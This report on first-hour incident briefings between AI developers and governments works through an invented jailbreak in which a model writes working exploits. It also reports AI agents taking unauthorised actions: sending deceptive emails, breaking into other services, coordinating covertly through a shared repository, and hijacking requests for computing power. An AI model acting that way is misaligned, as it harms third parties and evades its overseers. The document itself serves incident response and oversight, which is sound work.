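The report should also preserve disagreement among the people who wrote it. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, President Obama's advisers gave different odds that he was in the compound. The CIA's deputy director said 60% and some analysts said 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". If a raid was worth the risk at anything above 30%, say, both estimates supported it. In an AI scare, disagreement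 could easily affect the decision. If one engineer puts the chance of a real hazard at 1% and another at 9%, the average is 5%, but their estimates fall on opposite sides of a 2.5% threshold for acting. An official who sees both figures can ask the engineers why they disagree, and may learn more from the answer than from the average.

### When a number loses its context

On March 30, 1979, two days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a helicopter crew measured radiation of 1,200 millirems an hour about 130 feet above one of the plant's vent stacks. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's headquarters received the figure but weren't told where it had been measured. By coincidence, one of them had just calculated that a release from the plant could produce 1,200 millirems an hour at ground level, beyond the site boundary. The staff took the reading as confirmation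 and, without checking with the plant, advised Pennsylvania to evacuate people up to 10 miles downwind.

Governor Dick Thornburgh hesitated and called the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, who told him evacuation was unnecessary. Thornburgh advised people within 10 miles to stay indoors. Later that day, with the plant's condition still uncertain, he advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave.

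The reading was accurate, and its precision probably made it more convincing. But radioactive gas thins as it drifts from a stack, so a reading taken just above the stack is a poor guide to the dose in a nearby town. An AI test result can mislead in the same way. "The model's exploits worked 60% of the time" sounds alarming to an official who does not know that a publicly available rival model scored 55% on the same targets.

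Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) studied what happens when people retell official messages, and concluded that numbers convey uncertainty more accurately than words. At Three Mile Island, people repeated the number correctly but left out the one detail that gave it meaning. A developer should therefore put a result and its essential conditions in the same sentence, so that anyone who passes on the result is likely to pass on the conditions too.

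Speed is sometimes worth a loss of detail. American intelligence agencies have a channel called CRITIC for news that may need the president's immediate attention, such as signs of an imminent attack. CRITIC messages take priority over other traffic and are meant to reach the president within ten minutes. The sender reports what is known without waiting for a full analysis, then adds to the alert or corrects it in later messages.

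The system depends on recipients understanding that the first message is incomplete. The NRC's staff, by contrast, treated a fragment as a finished assessment. In the 14:00 example, a developer could send a CRITIC-style alert at 14:05 saying that an outside firm has reported working exploits, that nobody has yet confirmed it, and that the first test results should arrive by 14:50.

### Rewriting a bad sentence

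By 14:50 the developer has its results, and someone drafts this for officials: "We have high confidence that the reported jailbreak is unlikely to pose a serious risk, and we have seen no evidence of misuse."

The sentence mixes confidence with likelihood. "Serious risk" combines two questions, whether the jailbreak gives attackers a new ability and whether anyone is using it. "No evidence of misuse" is true only in the sense that the team does not yet know who owns the three accounts.

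The first fix is to replace the conclusion with the team's observations: the test scores of the jailbroken model and its public rival, and the three matching accounts.

The team should then state its inference that the jailbreak probably adds little, based on the similar scores. Suppose it puts the chance of a substantial gain for attackers at 5% to 15%. It should give that estimate in one sentence and explain in another that its confidence is low because 20 targets is a small sample.

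The team then asks what else could explain the results. The two models might have similar scores because both were trained on solutions to old public exercises, in which case the test would miss a real difference on unfamiliar software. One tester finds this persuasive and puts the chance of a substantial gain at 30%. The accounts already rank the three possible explanations.

Finally, the team lists what it does not know: who owns the accounts, and what is in the other 30% of the traffic. For the unsearched traffic it has no basis for an estimate, so Kent's advice applies, and it should say only that further misuse is possible. The result might read:

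> With the jailbreak, our model wrote working exploits for 12 of 20 test targets. A publicly available rival model did so for 11 without a jailbreak. Our model failed on all 20 harder targets. We put the chance that the jailbreak gives attackers a substantial gain at 5% to 15%. We have low confidence in this estimate because the sample is small and both models may have been trained on similar targets. For that reason, one of our testers puts the chance at 30%. Three accounts show the same pattern of use. They probably belong to testers, but we see a 15% chance that at least one belongs to an attacker. There may also be misuse in the 30% of traffic we have not searched. We expect to identify the account owners by 15:30.

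This takes about a minute to read aloud. It is less comfortable for the developer than the original because it gives officials grounds to act. If the losses at stake are like those in the earlier hypothetical case, even the bottom of the 5% to 15% range is above the 2.5% threshold for closing access. The new version also makes clearer a less drastic option that the first draft obscured, which is to suspend three accounts until 15:30. That would cause very little disruption and would block the only people the team has found using the technique.

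## What should the first-hour briefing contain, and what must be ready beforehand?

The rewritten statement tells officials what the tests found. To decide whether to act, they also need to know who can use the model, what the developer has already done, what else the developer could do and how long that would take. People under pressure forget such things, so a developer needs a fixed form. Most of its fields can come from emergency reports that other organisations already use.

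### Forms that already exist

CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023) require American civilian agencies to report a possible compromise of their information systems within an hour. The hour starts when the agency's top-level security or IT team identifies the incident, which may be long after an employee first noticed something odd. The rule does not bind private companies, which report voluntarily.

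The agency must supply seven pieces of information:

1. how badly the incident affects its services
2. what kind of information it has lost
3. how much time and help it will need to recover
4. when it first detected the activity
5. how many systems, records and users the incident affects
6. where on the network it saw the activity
7. whom to contact

The agency also adds the method of attack, the technical traces and its own countermeasures, if it knows any of them. CISA accepts best estimates and expects corrections later. It also moved the analysis of causes to the end of the process so that first reports would arrive sooner. An agency may enter "unknown" for the method of attack and "suspected but not identified" for an unconfirmed loss of data. Without these options, people tend to guess or leave the field blank.

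Agencies reporting an incident to CISA do not have to say who the attacker is or what the incident could do to the country, because CISA's analysts assess both. An AI developer can leave these questions to officials, who have the intelligence reports. CISA replies within an hour with a tracking number and a risk rating. A developer that got a similar reply would know that officials had received its brief and how seriously they took it.

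CISA has a separate ten-item list for people who have never reported an incident to it or don't have time to fill in its form. The list, reproduced in Healthcare IT News' *Hit with a cyberattack?*, ends with who else the person reporting has informed. In June 2026, that item would have helped officials work out whether the companies calling about Fable 5 were describing one finding or several.

The federal form has no field for the baseline, which is what the attacker could have done with other tools. An agency describing damage to its own systems has no reason to ask about that. In a capability scare the comparison may be the deciding factor, so the developer has to add it, along with a probability and a list of options.

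The closest American equivalent for AI is the set of information-sharing checklists in CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025. The playbook is about cybersecurity, so it is more useful when someone has attacked an AI system than when a user has got dangerous help from one.

The US standards agency NIST distinguishes adverse events from incidents in its revised guidance of April 2025, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). An adverse event is anything with a negative consequence. An incident actually or imminently endangers information or systems, or breaks the rules that protect them. Staff often need further analysis to tell whether an adverse event has become an incident. A capability scare begins before anyone has done that analysis, so the briefing should separate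 what someone has reported from what the developer has confirmed.

NIST's previous guide, from 2012, contained detailed instructions for handling an incident. Nelson and colleagues dropped them because the details change too often and differ too much between organisations for one document to cover. A developer can deal with the same problem by keeping the form short and stable, and putting details that change in supporting documents that staff update separately.

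### Twelve fields and when to fill them

The table applies the form to the invented report that reached the developer at 14:00. It assumes that the supporting documents already exist.

| Field | By 14:15 | By 14:30 | By 15:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was reported, by whom, when, and who else knows | Complete | Corrections | Corrections |
| What the developer has confirmed | Whether the prompts work at all | How often they work | Whether the exploits run |
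| Capability gain over the baseline | Results on file from before release | Tests running | Comparison on the same targets |
| Who has access, and where | Complete, from the access map | Checked | Checked |
| Signs of misuse | "Search starting" | Early matches, if any | Matches, and share of traffic searched |
| Severity grade | "Not yet graded" | "Not yet graded" | Provisional grade |
| Probability and confidence | "No estimate yet" | "No estimate yet" | Range, reasons and any dissent |
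| What the developer has done | Logs saved | Logs saved; first block in preparation | All steps, with times |
| Options, with cost and time to take effect | Standard list | List checked for this model | List adjusted to the findings |
| What is not known | Nearly everything | Main gaps | Gaps, with dates for answers |
| Next update | 14:30 | 15:00 | 15:30 |
| Named contact | Complete | Complete | Complete |

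The early columns are working drafts. In this example, the developer sends a short alert at 14:05 and the full brief at 15:00, but officials may call in between, as they did in June. If they call at 14:20, whoever answers can read out the current draft, including the entries marked "not yet graded".

One person should be responsible for the form and do no testing. Engineers in the middle of an experiment will not stop to update a document, and they may be reluctant to write down a result they expect to change.

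### The completed brief

At 15:00 the developer sends the page below. The numbers of successful exploits, the matching accounts and the probabilities come from earlier in the example. The other details are also invented.

| First-hour brief | Model M, version 2, 15:00 |
|---|---|
| **Reported** | At 14:00 an outside firm told us that a jailbreak makes Model M write working exploits. It sent us the prompts and says it has told nobody else. |
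| **Confirmed** | The jailbreak works on the public version with safeguards on. The exploits worked on 12 of 20 test targets. The model failed on all 20 harder targets. |
| **Gain over baseline** | A public rival model, without a jailbreak, broke 11 of the same 20 targets. It first missed four that our model broke, then broke two of those on retrying. Retests of both models continue. |
| **Access** | About 2 million accounts, on our own platform and two partner clouds. Nobody outside the company and those partners holds a copy of the model. |
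| **Signs of misuse** | Three accounts show the same pattern. We put the chance that all three belong to testers at 60%, that the use is otherwise legitimate at 25%, and that at least one belongs to an attacker at 15%. We have searched 70% of traffic. We know of no victim. |
| **Severity** | Provisionally CJS-0 if the rival can match our model on the last two targets, otherwise CJS-2. This grades the jailbreak. We know of no attack to grade. |
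| **Probability** | We see a 5% to 15% chance that the jailbreak gives attackers a substantial gain. One of our testers says 30%. |
| **Confidence** | Low. The sample is small, and both models may have been trained on similar targets. |
| **Done** | 14:05: saved logs. 14:40: blocked the firm's exact prompts, but two of five rewordings still work. 14:55: suspended the three accounts. 15:00: began switching on a stricter cyber filter, which takes ten minutes and will block about 4% of harmless coding requests. |
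| **Further options** | (A) Limit access to verified organisations: 30 minutes, cuts off about 90% of accounts. (B) Withdraw the model: 20 minutes on our platform, up to two hours on partner clouds. Either would disrupt two hospital groups, which need warning. We recommend neither before 15:30, but both would cost us revenue. |
| **Not known** | Who owns the three accounts; what is in the other 30% of traffic; whether the new filter stops the rewordings; whether the jailbreak works on our older models. |
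| **Next update** | 15:30, or at once if an account proves hostile. |
| **Contact** | Ana Reyes, duty officer, direct line on file. Can restrict or withdraw the model without further approval. |

The developer does not wait for permission to switch on the filter, because doing so takes little effort and is easy to reverse. Suspending the accounts is a harder decision, because it alerts an attacker that somebody has noticed. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal for responding to incidents with advanced AI models, points out that defenders sometimes leave an intruder alone for a while to find out who it is and what it wants. The developer and officials should settle beforehand who decides whether to suspend the accounts, since there will be little time to discuss it at 14:55.

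The brief must state how long each measure takes and how well it works. In the earlier hypothetical case, closing access cost $50 million to avert $2 billion of harm, which put the threshold at 2.5%. Suppose the new filter alone prevents 80% of that harm. Closing access would then avert only the remaining $400 million, and the threshold would rise to 12.5% (50 / 400), near the top of the developer's range of 5% to 15%. If the filter doesn't work, the threshold returns to 2.5%, which is below that range, and the case for closing access is strong. Finding out by 15:30 whether the filter stops the rewordings is therefore one of the most useful things the developer could do.

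A developer's recommendation deserves some suspicion, so the brief includes the revenue at stake. Leaving the recommendation out would be worse, because officials would probably ask for one anyway and the developer knows more than they do about what each restriction would break.

The page omits the prompts themselves. CISA tells agencies to keep sensitive personal information out of their incident reports, and a working jailbreak poses a similar risk because officials may forward the page to dozens of colleagues. The developer can send the prompts separately to the few people who will test them.

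### The spoken version

Some officials will hear the brief by telephone before they can read it. The duty officer might put it like this:

> This is Ana Reyes, the duty officer. I have authority to withdraw our model. An outside firm has found a jailbreak that makes the model write working exploits, and we have confirmed that it works. The jailbroken model broke 12 of 20 test targets. A publicly available rival model broke 11 without a jailbreak. We see a 5 to 15 percent chance that our model gives attackers a substantial gain. One tester puts it at 30 percent. We have low confidence in our estimate because the test was small. Three accounts show the same pattern. There is a 15 percent chance that at least one belongs to an attacker, so we have suspended all three. We have not searched 30 percent of our traffic. A stricter filter will be on in ten minutes. Withdrawing the model everywhere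 would take up to two hours. Do you want us to start withdrawing it? I will call again at 3:30. Please tell me what you have understood.

This takes about a minute to read aloud at a normal pace. It leaves out the severity grade, which a listener could confuse with a level on the federal cyber scale, and the details of who would lose access, which the official can ask about. It keeps the warning about two hours because an official who thinks the model can be withdrawn instantly may wait too long to request it.

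The request for a read-back at the end comes from hospitals. Doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift can use a format called I-PASS, which covers the severity of the illness, a summary of the patient, the actions needed, what might go wrong, and a "synthesis by receiver", in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points. At Three Mile Island, a read-back might have exposed the missing detail about where the helicopter had measured the radiation, but only if the caller knew that the detail mattered and noticed that the listener had left it out.

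### Do fixed formats help under pressure?

The best evidence also comes from medicine. In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (Arriaga, Bader and Wong, 2013), 17 operating-room teams from three institutions worked through 106 simulated emergencies. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and relied on memory for the rest. Teams missed 6% of the lifesaving steps with the checklists and 23% without them. Every team did better with them, and 97% of the participants said they would want the checklists used if they were the patient.

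Someone filling in a twelve-field brief would leave out nearly three fields at a 23% omission rate and fewer than one at 6%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often AI developers forget things in an emergency.

Other simulations support this. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* reports on one in a surgical ward, where staff omitted 33% of critical steps without a written aid and 10% with one. But *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, a randomised trial of emergency checklists with primary care staff in their own workplaces, found no significant effect. It suggests that earlier results from volunteers in simulators may not carry over to ordinary working conditions. Staff in the trial also used adrenalin injectors incorrectly 76% of the time, and a checklist is a poor substitute for practice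 with the device. Similarly, a form won't help a developer whose engineers have never reproduced a jailbreak.

People also forget to use the aids. Siddiqui, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Critical Event Checklists on Anaesthetist Performance*, note that staff often use them inconsistently even when they are at hand. A developer should therefore practise with the form, and preferably use it for minor jailbreak reports too, so that staff are familiar with it when a serious one arrives.

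The evidence on handoffs is closer to the developer's problem because it comes from real hospitals and concerns communication. In a 2014 study, nine residency programmes (hospital training programmes for doctors) in the United States and Canada adopted I-PASS. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%, according to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* attributes the gains to I-PASS combined with a bundle of measures for putting it into practice, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the five headings alone.

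Better handoffs do not always produce better results for patients. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 handoffs before and after surgeons adopted the I-PASS format. After 18 months, eight of the nine targeted elements had improved notably, but readmissions within 30 or 90 days had not changed significantly.

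An AI scare differs from all of these settings in ways that probably weaken the benefit. Surgical checklists contain steps that doctors already know work, but no one has comparable evidence about how to handle a jailbreak. Two doctors at a shift change want the same thing for the patient, whereas a developer may want to keep its model on the market while the official wants to avoid blame for a disaster. A form can keep an honest team from forgetting something, but it does much less to stop a team from leaving something out on purpose. Even then, a blank next to "signs of misuse" is harder to overlook than a missing sentence in an email.

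### The fact sheet, the access map and earlier results

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised and calls for tested playbooks for each role in the industry. In the 14:00 example, the developer can fill in several fields within 15 minutes because staff wrote the answers weeks earlier.

The first document is a one- or two-page fact sheet for each model. It lists the exact versions running, the safeguards on each way of accessing the model, the tools the model can use, and how long the company keeps logs. It should also explain what happens when a filter blocks a request, because an engineer woken at night may not remember that an older model sometimes answers instead, as happened with Fable 5.

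An access map shows who can use the model and through which companies. O'Brien and colleagues recommend recording everyone with access, how they connect, whose computers run the model and whether any partner holds a full copy. They also suggest sorting customers so that the developer can call those with safety-critical uses first. For a scare, the map must also list the customers whose traffic the developer cannot search, with a telephone number for each, and the groups it can cut off separately. With such a map, Anthropic could have told officials in June, before they drafted their order, that it had no way to cut off foreign users alone.

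Earlier test results save the most time. If the developer tested rival public models on its standard targets before release, the team has a baseline at 14:01 and can spend the hour testing the jailbroken model. The results need a date and the exact model versions, because a rival may have improved since. They should also show how the developer's own model performs without safeguards. If it never broke the harder targets in those tests, officials have good reason to think a jailbreak won't let it break them today, although better prompting or new tools could.

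This folder would be useful to an attacker because it describes the developer's defences and their gaps. The duty officer must also be able to open it when the company's network is down or compromised. A separate, encrypted copy that only a few people can open largely solves both problems.

### A tested list of restrictions

O'Brien and colleagues call the measures a developer can take after release "deployment corrections" and sort them into five types. The last column of the table shows how each type applies to the 14:00 example.

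| Type | Examples | Effect on the 14:00 scare |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block certain accounts; admit only approved users | Blocking stops the three accounts, but not someone who opens a new one |
| Frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Little, because one working exploit may be enough |
| Capability or feature limits | Filter outputs; limit how far the model can act alone | A filter may catch exploits, but also hinders defenders |
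| Use restrictions | Ban high-stakes applications; cut off outside tools | Attackers ignore bans; cutting off tools could slow an automated attack |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model; cut the power; delete it | Withdrawal ends use through the developer's services and breaks customers' products |

A list like this is little help in an emergency until staff have tested the measures. For each one, they should record when they last tested it, how long it took on every platform, who lost service and how they reversed it. Some chip and software companies already promise part of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the chipmaker NVIDIA's policy, which mentions returning to an earlier version of a model, withdrawing one and holding regular safety drills.

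The list should also state who may order each measure. In one of the proposal's fictional cases, a model starts hijacking other users' requests in the early hours to get more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off most customers. By 5am the security team has wrongly concluded that a person hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader follows the playbook, shuts the model down and alerts the government. The leader's authority to act saves time, but a developer working to a one-hour target would have called officials well before 5am, while the cause was still unknown.

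Some measures have to be automatic because people react too slowly. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. Automatic limits also produce false alarms, and customers lose service each time. The proposal therefore lets mild measures, such as a filter, trigger easily but sets a much higher bar for a shutdown.

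Customers who depend on the model need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Under the proposal, contracts would cover both this fallback and the developer's right to restrict the model in an emergency. A developer might also let a short list of critical customers keep their access when everyone else loses it, but this is not always safe. In another fictional case, the company decides against it because attackers could break into the approved accounts.

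The proposal leaves several problems open, and its authors acknowledge most of them:

- **Copies out of reach.** Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or a thief has taken them, none of the five types of correction can reliably reach the copies. The options field of the brief would then contain little except warning potential victims.
- **Costs to customers and the developer.** Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on them. A developer whose model runs inside thousands of products has far more to lose, and a less cautious competitor may pick up its customers.
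- **Returning to service.** O'Brien and colleagues want a very high bar before a demonstrably catastrophic model comes back, but they give no test for clearing it. Nor did officials have an agreed test in June 2026, when Anthropic and the government negotiated Fable 5's return over two weeks.

The last gap also affects the first hour, because a developer will be more willing to withdraw a model at 15:00 if it knows what evidence would let it restore the model the next day.

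### Written arguments for safety

A finding is much easier to interpret if the developer has already written down why it believes the model is safe enough to release. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers prepare a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model. The case is a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat, divided into specific claims with evidence for each. A developer might claim that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no cybersecurity training to find and exploit flaws in realistic conditions, and support the claim with an experiment comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

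Ortega then defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the case. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest, through a phone line or email address that officials monitor around the clock. Its first report would describe the events, their effects and what the developer had done about them. In Ortega's example, a developer takes six hours to report that someone has used its model to prepare an attack on the electricity grid. That report can identify the attacker, which few first-hour briefs could do. The longer deadline gives a developer time to consult experts, but it would also delay the warning to the electricity company.

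Suppose the developer in the 14:00 example had written a case with four claims. By 15:00 it could mark them like this:

| Claim written before release | Evidence at 15:00 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards stop the public model from writing working exploits | The jailbreak produced exploits that worked on 12 of 20 targets | False |
| Even a jailbroken model adds little to other public tools | A rival broke 11 of the same 20 targets | Still plausible, with weak support |
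| We would notice repeated misuse ourselves | An outside firm reported the jailbreak before we found the three accounts | Weaker |
| We can withdraw the model everywhere within two hours | No new evidence since the last drill | Unchanged |

The table shows officials which part of the argument has failed and what the rest now depends on. The first claim has failed, so the case for leaving the model open rests mainly on the second, which has little evidence behind it. In Ortega's example, the developer admits that its model can help with cyberattacks, so its case depends entirely on its safeguards resisting jailbreaks, and a single jailbreak undermines it. A developer that can defend several independent claims can still rely on the others when one fails.

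Ortega's definition gives a developer a reason to claim as little as possible, since fewer claims mean fewer incidents to report. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as "the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk". But the broader a claim is, the harder it is to tell whether a particular event weakens it, and Ortega sets no standard of evidence for deciding this.

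Jailbreaks would soon bring the agency more reports than it could read if developers claimed only that their safeguards were robust in their safety cases. Testers find jailbreaks in almost every model, and each one would weaken that claim. Developers could reduce the number of reports by making measurable claims. For example, if a developer claims that specialists need at least 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, only a universal jailbreak found in less time counts against the claim.

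Ortega also leaves open how the rules would apply to models with public weights, and limits the proposal to models that the public can use. Excluding unreleased models is a large gap at the end of 2026. The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December came from unreleased models, as did the visa applications that gave the White House task force its first case. A developer should therefore write a case before its own staff start using a powerful model, and include what the model can reach inside and outside the company.

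Officials could use these documents before any scare. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses a safety engineering method to trace how the controls on an AI system could fail and lead to a loss. It suggests that AI companies share the resulting scenarios with governments, which could use them to write response plans and run exercises. A joint exercise with the blank form would soon show which fields officials ignore and which of their questions it doesn't cover.

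A new model version, cloud partner or filter setting can make a fact sheet wrong overnight, and an official who relies on a wrong access map may order something the developer cannot do. Software can fill in the version numbers, platforms and account totals, but people still have to review the safety arguments and rerun the comparisons with rival models. Each document should therefore show when it was last reviewed and by whom. If a page is overdue for review when the scare begins, the developer can still use it, but the briefing should give the date of its last review.

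## Who should call whom, and how are the contacts agreed in advance?

A first-hour brief is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The White House and Anthropic still disagree about when their June 12 calls began, and Anthropic's chief executive may have taken more than an hour to come to the phone. A short written agreement and a few practice calls could have prevented much of that confusion.

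A contact list has to work in both directions and include outside testers, because the developer will not always be the caller. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026, during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards, so it held the evidence and the developers needed to hear from it. A Meta model broke into another company's service after Irregular, a testing contractor, misconfigured an evaluation.

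### A working arrangement

Each side names a duty officer who is on call at any hour, and a deputy. An office that opens 40 hours a week is closed for the other 128, so about three-quarters of scares that arrive at random times would come when it is closed. If each duty officer answers within ten minutes 90% of the time, both can be reached that quickly 81% of the time. An equally reliable deputy on each side raises that to 98%. The gain is smaller if one event can put an officer and their deputy out of reach, so the two should not share a flight or depend on the same phone network.

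The agreement should set out what each duty officer may do alone. The developer's chief executive might sign a page for the government to keep on file, allowing the developer's duty officer to suspend accounts, narrow access or withdraw a model for up to 24 hours. Without this page, officials may insist on speaking to the chief executive and lose time finding them. The government's duty officer needs written limits too. A developer told to "withdraw the model within 90 minutes" has to know whether this is a request or an order, what legal power supports it, and whether the caller can promise that a pause will end.

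Both sides also need protection against impostors, because caller ID is easy to fake and software can imitate a familiar voice. Someone posing as an official could get a model withdrawn or obtain working jailbreak prompts, and someone posing as the developer could start a scare or end a real one with a false reassurance. Whoever takes the call should write down the warning first, to avoid delay if the alarm is real, then hang up and ring back on the number in the agreed list, never on one the caller supplies. This check takes about a minute and should come before acting on the warning or sending anything sensitive.

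Some of the officials' evidence may be secret. If nobody at the developer has a security clearance, officials cannot lawfully describe that evidence, and the developer has to guess what it is rebutting. Clearances can take months and foreign citizens generally cannot get them, so a developer should put several engineers forward well before a scare. It also needs a secure room they can reach within the hour. Intelligence agencies can help by writing a "tear line", a version of a secret report that omits sources and methods and can go to people without a clearance.

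The ordinary line should run outside the developer's network, in case the scare concerns an agent loose inside it. OpenAI's security researchers described such a case in August. According to Nolan, agents in one of its evaluations had left notes for one another in an internal software repository, and eventually shared partial exploits and divided up work there. If a response team coordinates on the same systems as a rogue agent, the agent may learn the team's plans in advance.

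One lead agency should take the developer's call and inform the rest of the government. Otherwise the developer spends the hour repeating itself to several officials, who hear slightly different accounts and may make incompatible requests. The lead agency should tell the developer whom it has informed and when, so the developer can notice if an obvious office has been left out.

These arrangements decay without practice. If one entry in 20 on a contact list goes out of date each month, 46% of the list is wrong after a year. A monthly unannounced call, sometimes at 3am, is enough to find dead numbers. Twice a year, the two sides could also work through an invented scare that ends in a decision. They would record how long it took to reach a person with authority, pass on the main facts and confirm that the listener had understood them. Every message in a drill needs the word "exercise" at the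 top, because in 1979 NORAD's staff initially mistook test data for a Soviet missile attack.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. To them, the rocket resembled a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes Russian officers could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and it came down in the sea near Spitsbergen. Some specialists doubt that Russia was ever close to launching its own missiles.

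Norway had done what it was supposed to do, but the message never got from the Russian officials who received it to the crews who needed it, and Norway had no way of knowing. A reply from the foreign ministry would only have confirmed that the ministry had the letter.

Something similar may have happened with Fable 5. Anthropic had disclosed UK AISI's jailbreak at launch, but it is unclear whether the officials who called on June 12 knew about it. A developer that has briefed one agency should ask the people who would have to judge an alarm to confirm that they have the information too.

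### Fixed message formats

The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1987 to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, where staff exchange routine military notices around the clock over a dedicated link. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice before it launches a long-range ballistic missile, stating the planned date, launch area and impact area. This agreement did not cover the 1995 rocket because that was a research launch from Norway.

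Each type of notice has an agreed format, with the same items in the same order, so staff can translate it quickly and see if anything is missing. The fixed format also spares senders from choosing diplomatic wording and receivers from interpreting changes in tone. Limiting the channel to these notices helps keep it open when relations are bad. When Russia suspended its last remaining nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would continue to send launch notices under the 1988 agreement. A developer and a hostile administration could likewise keep exchanging short factual messages while they argue about other matters.

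The analogy is limited because a planned missile test is a familiar event whose details fit into a few boxes on a form, while somebody reporting a strange new behaviour needs room for free text. The messages around the report can still follow a pattern. In the 14:00 example, the two sides might exchange four messages.

| Message | Sender | Fixed items |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (14:05) | Developer | Real or exercise; model and version; what someone has reported; "unconfirmed"; time of next message |
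| Request | Officials | What they want; request or order; legal power; deadline; the evidence, or who may see it |
| Brief (15:00) | Developer | The twelve fields of the first-hour brief |
| Correction | Either | Number of the earlier message; the wrong entry; the right one |

The request would have been the most useful of these in June, when, according to Anthropic's sources, the first call gave a deadline but no details. An official who had to fill in the last item would have either supplied the evidence or admitted that no one at the company was allowed to see it.

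### What the executive order provides

Ten days before the order against Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It creates several contacts between developers and the government, but mostly for the period before a model's release. The NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others before deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers receive the results of the classified tests only "as appropriate".

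The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model in development is covered. A developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It can help the government choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. If a developer uses the 30 days well, government testers will already know the model when a scare begins, and the developer's engineers will know the testers by name.

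Another part of the order sets up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the Treasury forms with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Its job is to find and confirm software flaws, avoid duplicated scanning and distribute repairs. If a jailbroken model finds a serious flaw in a widely used program, the clearinghouse is a good place to report the flaw, but the order doesn't make it responsible for assessing the jailbreak.

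The order bars mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits, but the Commerce Department still used its export powers against Fable 5. A developer that calls officials voluntarily therefore can't be sure they won't respond with compulsory measures. The order also doesn't specify whom to call about a model that is already public.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by their August 1 deadline and presented it to companies at the White House on August 4, but they have not published it. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, a White House official defended this by saying that the government did not have to broadcast the document just because it wasn't marked secret. Companies at the meeting could not scan or photograph the framework, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, so they have been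 working largely from memory.

A colleague's memory of a meeting in August is a poor basis for an emergency procedure, because a duty officer cannot consult it at 3am. Companies that were not invited are worse off. They have to decide whether to join a scheme they have not read, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out on the day of the briefing.

The known details come from unnamed sources. Nolan reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but that officials have not clearly defined either condition. A mixed group of administration officials conducts the reviews, with no single agency in charge. Models whose weights anyone can download appear to be outside the framework. During a review, the government would hold the model in a high-security environment, and the company's employees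 would have limited access to it. If that is right, the two sides should agree on an exception for emergencies, because a developer cannot reproduce an alarming result within an hour if its engineers cannot use the model.

In September, Axios' sources said developers still didn't know how to engage the government or who reviews the models, among other basic questions. The framework's final text also contained no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents their models cause before release. That gap had become obvious after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

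Some secrecy is reasonable, because an attacker would like to know which test results trigger a government review, and publishing duty officers' telephone numbers would invite hoax calls. But neither concern is a reason to withhold the procedure from developers.

### Changes from September to December 2026

The White House has since added a new body and an accord with AI companies. Six companies signed the accord on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

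The Super Intelligence Force followed in October. Its heads are the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates consumer protection and competition (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On October 9 the task force told AI companies that they were obliged to report and fix security incidents. It named no penalties in its statement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

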